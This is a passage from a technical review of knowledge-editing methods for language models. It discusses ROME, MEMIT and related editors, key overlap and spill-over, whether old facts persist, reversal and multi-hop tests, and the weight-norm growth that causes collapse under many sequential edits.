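C + KₛKₛᵀ

This reduces the overlap between the edit and those keys. The table gives CounterFact scores with and without the added protection.

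| Model and editor | Generalization | Other subjects | Other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS without protection | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, RETS | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.0 | 79.4 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J, RETS without protection | 82.0 | 23.7 | 90.7 |
| GPT-J, RETS | 74.2 | 65.5 | 83.3 |

Without the protection, RETS spared the subject's other relations but damaged other subjects, the opposite of ROME's problem. This comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because RETS also edits a later layer than ROME. But the two versions of RETS differ only in the protection, which raised the score for other subjects by 33.5 points in GPT-2 XL and 41.8 in GPT-J. Since the facts and prompts stayed the same, this is good evidence that key overlap causes spill-over. The protection also lowered GPT-J's fluency score from 618 to 542.

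In one example, an edit changed Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL named Shanghai Shenhua as his club, but after a RETS edit it still named FC Barcelona. The ROME-edited model's answer was a club that fits with China rather than a repeat of the new object, "Chinese", so the edit's vector seems to carry broader associations that later layers use to answer other questions.

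Liu and colleagues chose the last relation token by tracing, in which they added noise to the words for the relation and then restored single MLP and attention outputs. In GPT-2 XL, restoring outputs at the last relation token recovered 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with at most 0.06 at any other position. But that token was also the last one in the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so a strong effect there doesn't show that the model stores facts under relations.

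Other attempts treat the relation itself as the answer. In *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023), for example, an edit should make the model complete "The relation between Lyon and Manila is" with "twin city". *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (Li, Chen and Wang, 2024) used rank-one edits for a similar task, with the word "relation" as the subject. Edits to layer 5 succeeded on 41.1% of paraphrases and edits to layer 17 on 40.7%, compared with 39.3% for the unedited model. These differences are too small to suggest that the edits changed a general entry for a relation.

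### Similar keys or similar meanings?

Subjects with similar meanings often have similar keys, so spill-over between them could have either cause. In Qwen, the keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" had a cosine similarity of about 0.5. After an edit to make the model output that Elon Musk had released the iPhone 16, it also output that he had released the iPhone 11, whether or not the editor used C. The two names share most of their tokens and much of their meaning, so this example doesn't show which explanation is right.

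Yan and colleagues tested rephrased names, which better separate the effect of a name's key from that of its meaning. Edits often failed to carry over between names with the same meaning but different keys, so they depended more on the key than on the meaning.

Dong and colleagues varied the distance between keys without changing the subject or the facts. With prompts such as "John Smith's father is", every fact in a batch had the same key in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. With "The name of the father of John Smith is", the words before the name differed between facts, and the average distance rose to 10.5. Batches about different people averaged about 26. MEMIT's edits succeeded more often as the distance grew. A shared subject alone therefore doesn't explain the conflict, though the prompts' wording changed along with the keys.

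"Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization" considers a possible cause besides key similarity, namely how strongly pretraining had tied facts together in the model's weights. This measure tracked the intended spread of edits to related facts more closely than the damage. These are only correlations, and the analysis doesn't control for meaning or wording. The paper's editor also shrinks the residual for edits whose keys lie close to those of protected facts. Removing this shrinkage lowered the score for the subject's other relations from 72.4% to 56.1% in a Llama 3 model, which fits the formula's prediction that damage depends on the residual as well as the overlap.

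No study seems to have fully separated the effect of overlapping keys from the effect of similar meaning. That would require pairs of subjects with similar meanings whose keys overlap little, and pairs with unrelated meanings whose keys overlap strongly. Names with similar endings, such as Mayakovsky and Bukovsky, could supply the second kind of pair if the people had little else in common. Researchers could then edit one subject in each pair and test whether the other subject's facts change, using prompts that omit the edited subject's name.

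## Does an edit replace the old fact?

Edited models still give the old answer to some prompts and often fail to use the new one in related questions. If a model kept each fact as one key–value pair in one matrix, overwriting the pair would change every answer that depends on it. Other parts of the model may hold copies of the old fact. Or the edit may only add a strong cue, which the subject's name triggers but some other questions don't. It's also possible that some of the tests require inferences that unedited models can't make either.

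### What remains after an edit

ROME completely removes the edited key's old value from one matrix, because Ŵk\* = v\*. It leaves the other layers' weights unchanged, so the edit has to outweigh anything they add in favour of the old answer.

The old value can also come back within the edited matrix. Suppose a new context shifts the subject's key from k\* to k, and the original matrix returned about the same value for both. After the edit, the output for k is

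Ŵk ≈ (1 − p)·Wk\* + p·v\*

With an overlap p of 0.4, the output is 60% old value and 40% new. Yan and colleagues found overlaps in this range when a long unrelated passage came before the prompt. Changing the context can therefore partly undo an edit, even if the model has no second copy of the fact.

### Old answers that return

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, looked for contexts that bring the old answer back. They put one of three texts before the edited prompt: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question that suggests it, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The table shows how often, in per cent, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct then gave the old answer. Without the added text, nearly all of these edits had succeeded.

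| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| MEND | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

These figures overstate how often edits fail in general. Xie and colleagues built the test set by editing facts with ROME, MEMIT and MEND and keeping only the cases in which the old answer came back after at least one of these edits.

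They then traced how the old answer returns by copying internal states from runs with the added text into runs without it. At the last subject token, states from the early layers mainly made the new answer less likely. The new answer still ranked above the old one there, so the added text seems to weaken the edit at this point without restoring the old fact. A reduced overlap would have roughly this effect.

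The old answer gained its lead later, at the end of the prompt, through attention. In the ROME-edited LLaMA model, Xie and colleagues identified heads in layers 23 to 31 whose outputs pointed to the old answer. Setting the outputs of the most prominent heads to zero lowered the old answer's average probability from 57.2% to 35.6%, but raised the new answer's only from 16.5% to 20.7%. These heads therefore explain only part of the effect.

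Xie and colleagues conclude that the heads' output matrices encode the original knowledge. But the added texts name the old answer, and a head that only copies words from earlier in the prompt would produce the same result. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that unedited models are also prone to such copying when a false object comes before a question. A useful control would name an answer that the model had never associated with the subject.

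A second experiment partly avoids this problem. Xie and colleagues trained a small LLaMA model to stop answering questions about certain topics, then searched for strings of tokens that made it answer again, which didn't have to contain the answer. Removing the most relevant tenth of the directions in certain heads' output matrices cut the answer's probability from 54.0% to 29.0%. This is better evidence that attention can carry information that survives a weight change, though the change here was unlearning by gradient ascent, not a rank-one edit.

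### Choosing between the old answer and the new

*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests edited models with multiple-choice questions that offer both the old answer and the new one. It uses "surface compliance" for cases in which a model writes the new answer when asked directly but doesn't choose it from the options.

Standard scoring is more lenient, partly because it often uses teacher forcing. When an answer has several tokens, the test supplies the correct earlier tokens before the model predicts each later one, so an early mistake doesn't affect later predictions. The table compares this method with two stricter ones after 1,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The unedited model scores above zero because the new answers in this test are true.

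| Editor | Correct tokens supplied | Model writes the whole answer | Model chooses the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7 | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 37.3 |

RLEdit and UltraEdit mostly fail the multiple-choice test. On the original question, RLEdit had made the new answer far more probable than the old one, yet on the multiple-choice version the model chose it only slightly more often than before the edit. AlphaEdit, the only one of the three that changes down-projections, mostly passes. Its result shows that an edit to those matrices can carry over to a format in which the model has to output a letter instead of a name. RLEdit and UltraEdit change the matrices before the nonlinearity, in later layers. The three editors also calculate their updates differently, so the comparison doesn't show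 that location made the difference.

Gu and colleagues also added passages to the prompt that supported either the old or the new answer. A passage supporting the old answer cut AlphaEdit's score from 79.4% to 5.9%, while a passage supporting the new answer raised the unedited model's score from 33.7% to 88.5%. Context can therefore override facts learned in ordinary training as well as edited ones, so an edited model's return to the old answer when the prompt supports it is weak evidence that a copy of the old fact survived.

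They then tested whether edits can be reversed. After the first 1,000 edits, they replaced the same facts with false answers, then wrote the original edits again. AlphaEdit's score for the current target was 79.4% after the first round, 56.6% after the second and 56.8% after the third. If each edit cleanly replaced a stored value, the third round should have matched the first. The lower score may mean that some trace of the earlier values remained, but general damage from 3,000 edits could have had the same effect.

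### Letting the model write its own answer

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined how much scores depend on the way a test collects answers. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and used edits to correct each model's wrong answers. In Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods averaged 38.5% under realistic conditions, whereas editing papers commonly report about 96%.

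Two editors that store edits outside the original weights lower this average, with scores of 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME, in a version with a corrected key calculation, scored 58.5%, and MEMIT scored 55.2%. The unedited model had failed all of these questions, so ROME and MEMIT each corrected more than half of its errors.

Yang and colleagues then changed the scoring method one step at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8B. The table gives the percentage of successful edits, with and without a task instruction before the question.

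| Scoring method | ROME, no instruction | MEMIT, no instruction | ROME, instruction | MEMIT, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tokens supplied | 98.5 | 96.5 | 93.0 | 90.7 |
| Model writes its own tokens | 96.7 | 92.9 | 85.1 | 78.6 |
| Another model judges the answer, instead of token matching | 95.4 | 88.6 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Model also decides when to stop | 47.8 | 46.1 | 55.6 | 52.9 |

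For ROME without an instruction, teacher forcing accounts for less than two points of the drop. Nearly all of the drop comes from the last step, where the test no longer cuts the answer off at the correct length. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept going. One kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and another wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

These failures matter to anyone who wants to use the edited model, but they don't show the old fact returning. They fit better with the idea that the edit is a strong cue. The search for v\* raises the probability of the new answer's tokens but doesn't train the model on what to write afterwards.

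### The reverse direction

Suppose an edit makes Paris the capital of England. The model should then answer "Paris" to the reverse question, "What is the capital of England?" In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) built the BAKE benchmark to test this. They kept only edits for which the unedited model gave the original answer to the reverse question (here, "London"), so every unedited model scores zero on the new answer. The table gives results for LLaMA-3 8B. IKE puts the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt without changing any weights.

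| Editor | Edited direction | Reverse question | Reverse statement, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7 | 0.2 | 34.9 |
| MEMIT | 97.7 | 0.2 | 28.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.5 | 0.9 | 30.2 |
| IKE | 98.0 | 51.8 | 76.8 |

The editors that change weights almost never produced the new reverse answer, and the old one stayed about as probable as before. A linear memory would behave this way, as with the edit to Canada's capital, because the reverse question uses a different key. The yes-or-no version scores higher, perhaps because it mentions both places, though a general shift towards "yes" would also raise the scores.

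Reverse questions are also harder for unedited models, but by much less. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could produce it after reading the text that originally led up to it. Among stored facts, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% in the original direction and 74.0% in reverse when it answered immediately. When it reasoned first, the gap shrank from nine points to two. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models.

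GPT-5 is much larger than LLaMA-3 8B, but BAKE has its own baseline. Before editing, its models could already answer the reverse questions about the original facts, so the difficulty of the test can't explain scores below 1% after editing. More plausibly, training had stored the two directions of each fact separately, and the edit changed only one.

The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to reliably recall about a quarter to a third of them. Similarly, an edited model may still store the old fact even if it no longer gives the old answer.

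Diffusion language models allow a more direct test of the key explanation, because they can read a fact from either end. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* compares three kinds of edit in the model LLaDA-8B:

- **A key from the subject only.** The reverse score stayed at its baseline, moving from 22.4% to 22.5%. On reverse questions, the whitened overlap with the edit averaged 0.08.
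- **A second key from the object.** The overlap rose to 0.56 and the reverse score to 42.0%.
- **Keys averaged over many partly masked versions of the statement.** The overlap rose only to 0.61, but the score reached 63.2%.

Adding the second key let the edit affect answers to the reverse question, as the linear account predicts. The change in overlap is too small to explain the last improvement. In that version, the search also had to find one value that worked for all the masked statements, so the quality of the value probably mattered too.

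Models may not have to store the two directions of a fact separately. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* reports that edits spread correctly to reverse facts in models that had learned a bilinear structure, but not in models that hadn't. Roughly, a bilinear model represents each relation as a matrix linking the subject and object vectors, so it can use the same matrix in both directions.

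### Questions that need a second fact

A multi-hop question combines the edited fact with another fact. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should answer "French" when asked which language people speak in the Space Needle's city. In 2023, Zhong, Wu and colleagues introduced MQuAKE, a benchmark of such questions, and found that editing methods that wrote individual facts well were unreliable on these questions.

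Ye and colleagues argue that much of this failure comes from the way researchers test. The usual test gives the model an unfinished sentence and checks whether the final answer comes next. Ye and colleagues instead asked edited chat models two-step questions, as a user would, and let the models reply freely. Another model scored how well each reply agreed with the edited fact, and the researchers converted the scores to a 0–100 scale.

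| Model | Unedited | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

The same edits looked much worse on unfinished sentences. In 29% to 45% of prompts, models edited with ROME and MEMIT favoured the edit's new object, which answers only the first step. In the Space Needle example, the model would answer "Paris" when asked about the language.

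Most chat replies got either the top score or zero. For ROME in Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7% got the top score and 24.2% got zero. After editing, 81.3% of correct replies gave the steps in order, naming the new object before the final answer. The unedited model gave the steps in order in 75% of its correct replies to multi-hop questions.

The order of the steps may explain why chat helps. Once the model has written "Paris", the word is part of the text, so the model can start again at the first layer and look up the language using the key for Paris. To answer in one step, it would have to find the language in layers above the ones that produced "Paris", and those layers may not store it. If so, failure on an unfinished sentence shows little about whether the edit replaced the old fact, because unedited models also tend not to answer in one step.

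The unedited models' low scores show only that these models rarely give the new answer by chance, not how often they correctly answer two-step questions about unedited facts. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the remaining failure comes from the edit and how much from weak reasoning.

Reasoning in steps won't help with every consequence of an edit. Editors generally struggled with the wider range of consequences in RippleEdits, such as the new siblings a person may have after an edit changes their mother. A model could work out these siblings from the new mother's other children. But it may also have learned the old siblings as a separate fact about the person, which it can recall without using the edited fact.

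## Why models break down when edits accumulate

The interference formula predicts that a model will gradually lose old facts and earlier edits as edits accumulate. But many edited models suddenly stop working, which the formula does not predict.

### Gradual and sudden forgetting

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time. They drew four random samples of 1,000 facts from CounterFact, with no subject repeated within a sample. As the edits accumulated, they checked whether new edits still worked, how many earlier edits the model had forgotten, and how well it did on four standard language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review.

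With ROME, the model declined in two phases. At first nearly every new edit worked, but the neighbourhood score fell steadily, the model slowly forgot earlier edits, and its results on the language tasks got worse. Then a single edit made it forget almost all the earlier ones. The model could no longer do the language tasks, and further edits began to fail. The second phase began after about 100 edits in some samples and about 1,000 in others.

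MEMIT showed the same two phases. Constrained fine-tuning declined only gradually, but it lost earlier edits much faster than ROME did. MEND lost earlier edits almost immediately.

In later experiments, models broke down at very different points. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, also edited one fact at a time, and counted a model as collapsed once its overall CounterFact score was 60 or lower. Llama-3-8B collapsed after 400 edits with MEMIT and 4,000 with AlphaEdit, and GPT-J after 1,600 with MEMIT and 17,000 with AlphaEdit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, edited Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. Its scores on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, were close to zero after 3,000 edits with MEMIT and 8,000 with AlphaEdit.

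The number of facts that can be edited before the same model breaks down differs tenfold between MEMIT and AlphaEdit. This suggests that the way an editor changes the matrices matters more than how full they are. If full matrices were the only cause, both editors should break the model after roughly the same number of facts.

### Single edits that destroyed a model

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli called the edits that ended the gradual phase "disabling edits". On average, these moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced them to a fault in ROME's released code.

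In several places, ROME's formula uses k\*, the subject's key averaged over prompts with random beginnings. In some of these places, the code used the key from the plain prompt instead. Writing u for that plain key, the code computed

Δ = (v\* − Wu)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹u)

The correct denominator, k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*, is the squared length of the whitened key, so it is always positive. The code instead divides by the dot product of two different whitened keys, which can be close to zero. This dot product equals the correct denominator times p, the share of an edit to k\* that would normally reach the plain key u, so the weight change grows by a factor of about 1/p. If p is 1%, the code makes the change about 100 times too large so that u still returns exactly v\*.

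Using the same key throughout removed the disabling edits. The table gives CounterFact scores for GPT-J after 5,000 sequential edits.

| Version of ROME | Overall | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 57.5 | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 |
| Averaged key throughout | 80.2 | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 |
| Plain key throughout | 75.6 | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 |

The corrected editor still damages the model gradually. With the averaged key, specificity was 80.6% for separate single edits, so accumulating the 5,000 edits lowered it by about 21 points. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli acknowledge that the updates keep getting larger and that performance on other tasks still declines after many edits.

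*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) also attributes the collapse to the mixed keys. Using the averaged key throughout kept the model stable, but most edits to the facts that had previously caused a collapse failed. Putting one of the random beginnings before the test prompt raised efficacy on these facts to 100% in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, although generalization reached only 17% and 33%, respectively. A linear memory would behave this way if the plain prompt's key hardly overlapped with the key used for the edit.

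The fault can't explain every sudden collapse, because MEMIT also breaks models abruptly. For a single fact, MEMIT divides by λ + q, which is never smaller than λ, so its updates can't become huge in the same way.

### How edits enlarge the weights

Broken models usually have abnormally large weights in the edited layers. The standard measure of their size is the Frobenius norm, ‖W‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Liu, Zhu and colleagues derived how this norm changes with each edit.

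Start with an editor that ignores C. For a key k, let v_old be the value that the matrix returns before the edit and v_new the value that it should return afterwards. The edit adds (v_new − v_old)kᵀ/‖k‖² to W. We can split each row of W into a part that points along k and a part perpendicular to k. The edit leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. The part along k has a total squared size of ‖v_old‖²/‖k‖² before the edit and ‖v_new‖²/‖k‖² after it. So

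‖W_n‖² = ‖W_{n−1}‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²)/‖k‖²

The earlier two-key memory confirms this. Its matrix, with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), has a squared norm of 3.125. Changing the second key's value from (0, 1) to (1, 1) without C gave the rows (1.6, 0.05) and (0, 1.25), with a squared norm of 4.125. The increase of 1 equals the increase in the value's squared length, from 1 to 2.

An editor that uses C follows the same rule, with the whitened key in place of k and WC^(1/2) in place of W. When C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, ‖WC^(1/2)‖² is the average squared length of the layer's output on that text. Writing a value longer than the old one therefore increases this average, even if the text is unrelated to the edit.

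This doesn't yet imply exponential growth. For that, Liu, Zhu and colleagues rely on measurements made while a model was being edited. The length of the keys hardly changed, but the values grew with the weights, roughly as

average ‖v_new‖² ≈ s_new·‖W‖² + b_new

average ‖v_old‖² ≈ s_old·‖W‖² + b_old

The slope for the new values, s_new, was consistently larger than s_old. Substituting both lines into the rule for the norm gives

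‖W_n‖² ≈ R·‖W_{n−1}‖² + a constant, where R = 1 + (s_new − s_old)/‖k‖²

Each edit multiplies the squared norm by about R, which is greater than 1, so even a small excess over 1 compounds quickly. With R = 1.002, and ignoring the constant, the squared norm would be about 7 times as large after 1,000 edits and about 22,000 times as large after 5,000. In Llama-3 and GPT-J edited with MEMIT, the logarithm of the norm did rise nearly linearly with the number of edits.

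The algebra of linear memories explains only part of this feedback loop. Overlapping keys carry the effects of earlier edits into the output for the next subject, making v_old longer. If all the whitened keys were perpendicular, each edit would start from the original output and the loop would never begin. The other part comes from the search for the value, which starts from the current output and adds a vector δ to it. MEMIT limits the length of δ, but only as a fraction of the running state's length, so the limit probably loosens as the state grows.

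### Stopping the growth

To measure how large the weights can become, Zhang and colleagues wrote 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J with MEMIT, in batches of 100, and recorded the norm of the down-projection in layer 3.

| Edits | Norm with MEMIT | Norm with MEMIT and REVIVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.5 | 105.5 |
| 2,000 | 5,590 | 153.6 |
| 4,000 | 8,650 | 156.5 |
| 6,000 | 13,012 | 159.3 |
| 8,000 | 13,872 | 161.4 |
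| 10,000 | 20,947 | 163.5 |

The norm grew about 200-fold, rising 53-fold in the first 2,000 edits and less than fourfold in the next 8,000. If it had kept growing exponentially at its initial rate, it would have reached about 44 billion. The exponential formula therefore fits the growth before collapse better than the growth after it, perhaps because the value search works differently in a model that is already broken.

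The growth was also very uneven. The sum of the entries' absolute values rose less than sixfold, so a small share of the entries must account for most of the 200-fold increase.

The other column shows the effect of REVIVE, a filter that Zhang and colleagues designed to protect the strongest directions of the original matrix. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, each mapping one input direction to one output direction with a certain strength. In Llama-3-8B, the strongest pieces, which made up 5% of the total strength, alone recovered about 63% of the model's performance on language tasks. Random changes to the strongest directions did far more harm than changes of the same size to weak ones. REVIVE removes the part of each update that involves the strongest input or output directions. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, it raised MEMIT's efficacy from 62.3% to 95.6%.

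Zhang and colleagues think that damage to these directions is a primary cause of collapse, but the timing does not fit this explanation well. In a run of 2,000 edits, performance fell quickly after about 1,000, while the overall similarity of the strongest pieces to the original ones dropped sharply only after about 1,500. Individual directions had been rotating before that, so some of the damage may have come earlier. REVIVE also keeps the norm small, so it is hard to tell whether the direction or the size of the updates matters more.

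Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested the feedback loop more directly by changing only the length of the new values. They made 1,000 trial edits to the unedited model, measured the typical length of v_new, and then rescaled every later value to that length. This makes s_new zero and brings the factor R below 1, so the norm should settle at a finite level. The table shows how many edits each model took before its overall CounterFact score fell to 60.

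| Model and editor | Original values | Rescaled values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 4,000 | No collapse in 20,877 edits |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 17,000 | No collapse in 20,877 edits |

Rescaling did not work simply by weakening every edit. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues edited 1,000 facts separately, MEMIT's overall score was 88.5 without rescaling and 89.2 with it. Varying the length between 4.6 and 6.0 changed AlphaEdit's score after 4,000 edits by less than one point.

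Results from reordering the edits also fit the idea that large early changes make later ones worse. Liu, Zhu and colleagues sorted facts by the size of the change MEMIT would make to the original model for each one. After 300 edits, MEMIT scored only 51.5 with the largest changes first, compared with 84.9 with the smallest first. Rescaling the values raised both scores to about 91. However, the 300 edits covered different facts in the two runs, so order may not explain the whole difference.

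MEMIT still collapsed when its values were rescaled to a normal length, so growing values are not the only problem. Rescaling kept AlphaEdit from collapsing, but its edits still spilled over to similar subjects. After the full sequence, its specificity in Llama-3-8B was 60.4%, compared with 89.8% for the unedited model.

### Matching the batch solution one edit at a time

In "Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit", Liu and colleagues compared sequential editing with the solution batch editing would give for the same facts. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 sequential edits, while a single batch of 10,000 edits still worked. They then derived a sequential rule that reaches the batch solution after every edit.

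Let r_i be the residual for fact i in the original model, so r_i = v_i − W₀k_i. For the first j facts, define two running sums:

A_j = λC + k₁k₁ᵀ + … + k_jk_jᵀ

B_j = r₁k₁ᵀ + … + r_jk_jᵀ

MEMIT's batch formula gives a total weight change of Δ_j = B_jA_j⁻¹, which means that Δ_jA_j = B_j. Now add another fact with key k and residual r. The new sums are A_{j+1} = A_j + kkᵀ and B_{j+1} = B_j + rkᵀ, so the new batch solution must satisfy

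Δ_{j+1}A_{j+1} = Δ_jA_j + rkᵀ

Replacing A_j with A_{j+1} − kkᵀ turns the right-hand side into

Δ_jA_{j+1} + (r − Δ_jk)kᵀ

Multiplying by the inverse of A_{j+1} gives the rule:

Δ_{j+1} = Δ_j + (r − Δ_jk)kᵀA_{j+1}⁻¹

Engineers use the same kind of calculation, called recursive least squares, to update a fit as new data arrive. The editor doesn't need a list of the earlier facts, because the sums contain all the information about them that the calculation uses.

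The rule differs from repeated MEMIT in two ways. A_{j+1} includes the keys of all earlier edits, so a new edit avoids disturbing them. The term Δ_jk subtracts what the earlier edits already add to the output for the new key. Many sequential editors, including AlphaEdit, now include the earlier keys but omit this subtraction. They search for a correction in the edited model and add it to the current output, so any drift in that output becomes part of the new target.

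### Three rates of growth

Liu and colleagues also derive upper bounds on the weight norm after t edits, assuming no residual is longer than C_r and no key longer than C_k.

- **Ignoring earlier edits**, as repeated ROME and MEMIT do, limits each update to a fixed size. The norm can grow in proportion to t: ‖W_t‖ ≤ ‖W₀‖ + C_r·t/(2√λ_min), where λ_min measures how well the old keys cover the direction they cover least.
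- **Protecting earlier keys** makes the inverse matrix shrink as edits accumulate. The update at step t is at most a constant divided by t, and adding these up gives logarithmic growth: ‖W_t‖ ≤ ‖W₀‖ + (C_rC_k/α)(1 + log t).
- **Matching the batch solution** divides a sum of t terms by a matrix that also grows in proportion to t. The limit doesn't depend on t: ‖W_t‖ ≤ ‖W₀‖ + C_rC_k/α.

The constant α measures how well the keys cover every direction on average.

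A memory with a single weight shows that these rates can occur. In this example, every key and every residual is 1, and the old knowledge counts as one key. The table shows how far the weight moves from its starting point.

| Editing rule | Update at step t | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores earlier edits | 1/2 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Protects earlier keys | 1/(t + 1) | 6.5 | 8.8 |
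| Matches the batch solution | Total change is t/(t + 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

For the first two rules, a residual that stays at 1 means that the target is always one more than the matrix's current output. If the target were fixed, the residual would shrink and even the first rule would converge. A single weight could easily store one fixed value, so the unlimited growth in this example comes from the target increasing with each edit.

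These limits take C_r as fixed, so they are compatible with the exponential growth that Liu, Zhu and colleagues found, because the values in those measurements grew with the weights. If the residuals grow too, each update scales with the weight norm, and growth compounds instead of staying linear. "Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit" acknowledges that C_r and C_k can rise with the weights near collapse. The batch-equivalent rule avoids this because it takes its residuals from the original model, whose outputs don't change.

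In both analyses, the norm doesn't have to rise with every edit. It falls whenever a new value is shorter than the one it replaces, and Liu and colleagues saw it vary widely from edit to edit, especially in GPT-J.

The condition on α can't hold for 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, because their keys span at most 10,000 of the 14,336 dimensions of the key space. The logarithmic and constant limits therefore don't strictly apply to a run of that length. Without the condition, a similar argument still shows that the change under the batch-equivalent rule grows no faster than the square root of the number of edits, t.

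### Ten thousand edits in practice

Liu and colleagues tested the rules on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, writing 10,000 facts one at a time and scoring only the model's top answer. Editors that ignored earlier edits usually failed within a few hundred edits. Protecting earlier keys let editors last for thousands, but with MEMIT the norm still rose abruptly at around 6,000 edits, as editing scores and performance on a sentiment task fell sharply. The batch-equivalent versions lasted for all 10,000 edits.

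The table gives results, in per cent, for the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT in Qwen3-8B on CounterFact. MMLU tests general and professional knowledge.

| Edits | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Sentiment task | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 83.0 | 72.5 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 84.0 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 81.5 | 70.5 |

The weight norms grew slowly between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, from 170 to 212 in layer 4 and by 4% to 12% in the other four edited layers.

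The low specificity mostly reflects the strict scoring. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two editors that leave the original weights unchanged scored 21.6% on specificity after 10,000 edits. The batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit reached 92.5% efficacy and scored 20.8% on specificity, so it did little extra damage to the tested facts.

Smaller repairs to each update were much less effective. Liu and colleagues tried four methods that trim or project a weight change after an editor has calculated it. When applied to a version of AlphaEdit that ignored earlier edits, these methods delayed the collapse by only a few hundred edits.

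The batch solution shows that the same layers can hold 10,000 new facts while the model keeps most of its general abilities. Repeated MEMIT breaks down long before that number, so much of the breakdown must come from how it updates the weights. This is good evidence that the repeated edits didn't fail because the layers ran out of room, although crowding can still explain why edits interfere with each other.

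Capacity may still matter over a longer run of edits. Even with the batch solution, efficacy fell by more than seven points between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, and 10,000 is below the number of entries in a single key vector in these models. The result also concerns facts that an editor writes, which may not have the same form as facts the model learned in training.

Some of the remaining losses come from rounding errors, which build up because the fastest version of the batch-equivalent rule updates the inverse matrix step by step. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-8B, this version's efficacy was 81.2%, compared with 91.3% for the batch solution. Recomputing the inverse after every edit raised efficacy to 88.2%. Only recomputing the whole change from the original weights matched the batch score.

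### When edits change the keys themselves

The exact match with batch editing requires the keys and residuals to stay fixed. In these experiments, Liu and colleagues calculated both from the original model and set separate targets for each edited layer. MEMIT usually edits the layers in order, so changing one layer alters the keys in the next, and a sum of old keys gradually goes out of date.

Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters by applying their rule to the usual procedure in Qwen3-8B. The table shows efficacy after 10,000 edits.

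| Method | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| One batch | 92.1 | 91.3 |
| Sequential, values from the original model | 89.7 | 88.8 |
| Sequential, values from the edited model | 93.8 | 98.3 |

With values from the original model, the sequential version scored two or three points lower than the batch version. Searching for values in the edited model instead raised its score above the batch version's, presumably because the new values could compensate for changes in the earlier layers. So an editor can safely search for values in an edited model, at least if it keeps recalculating the total change from the original weights.

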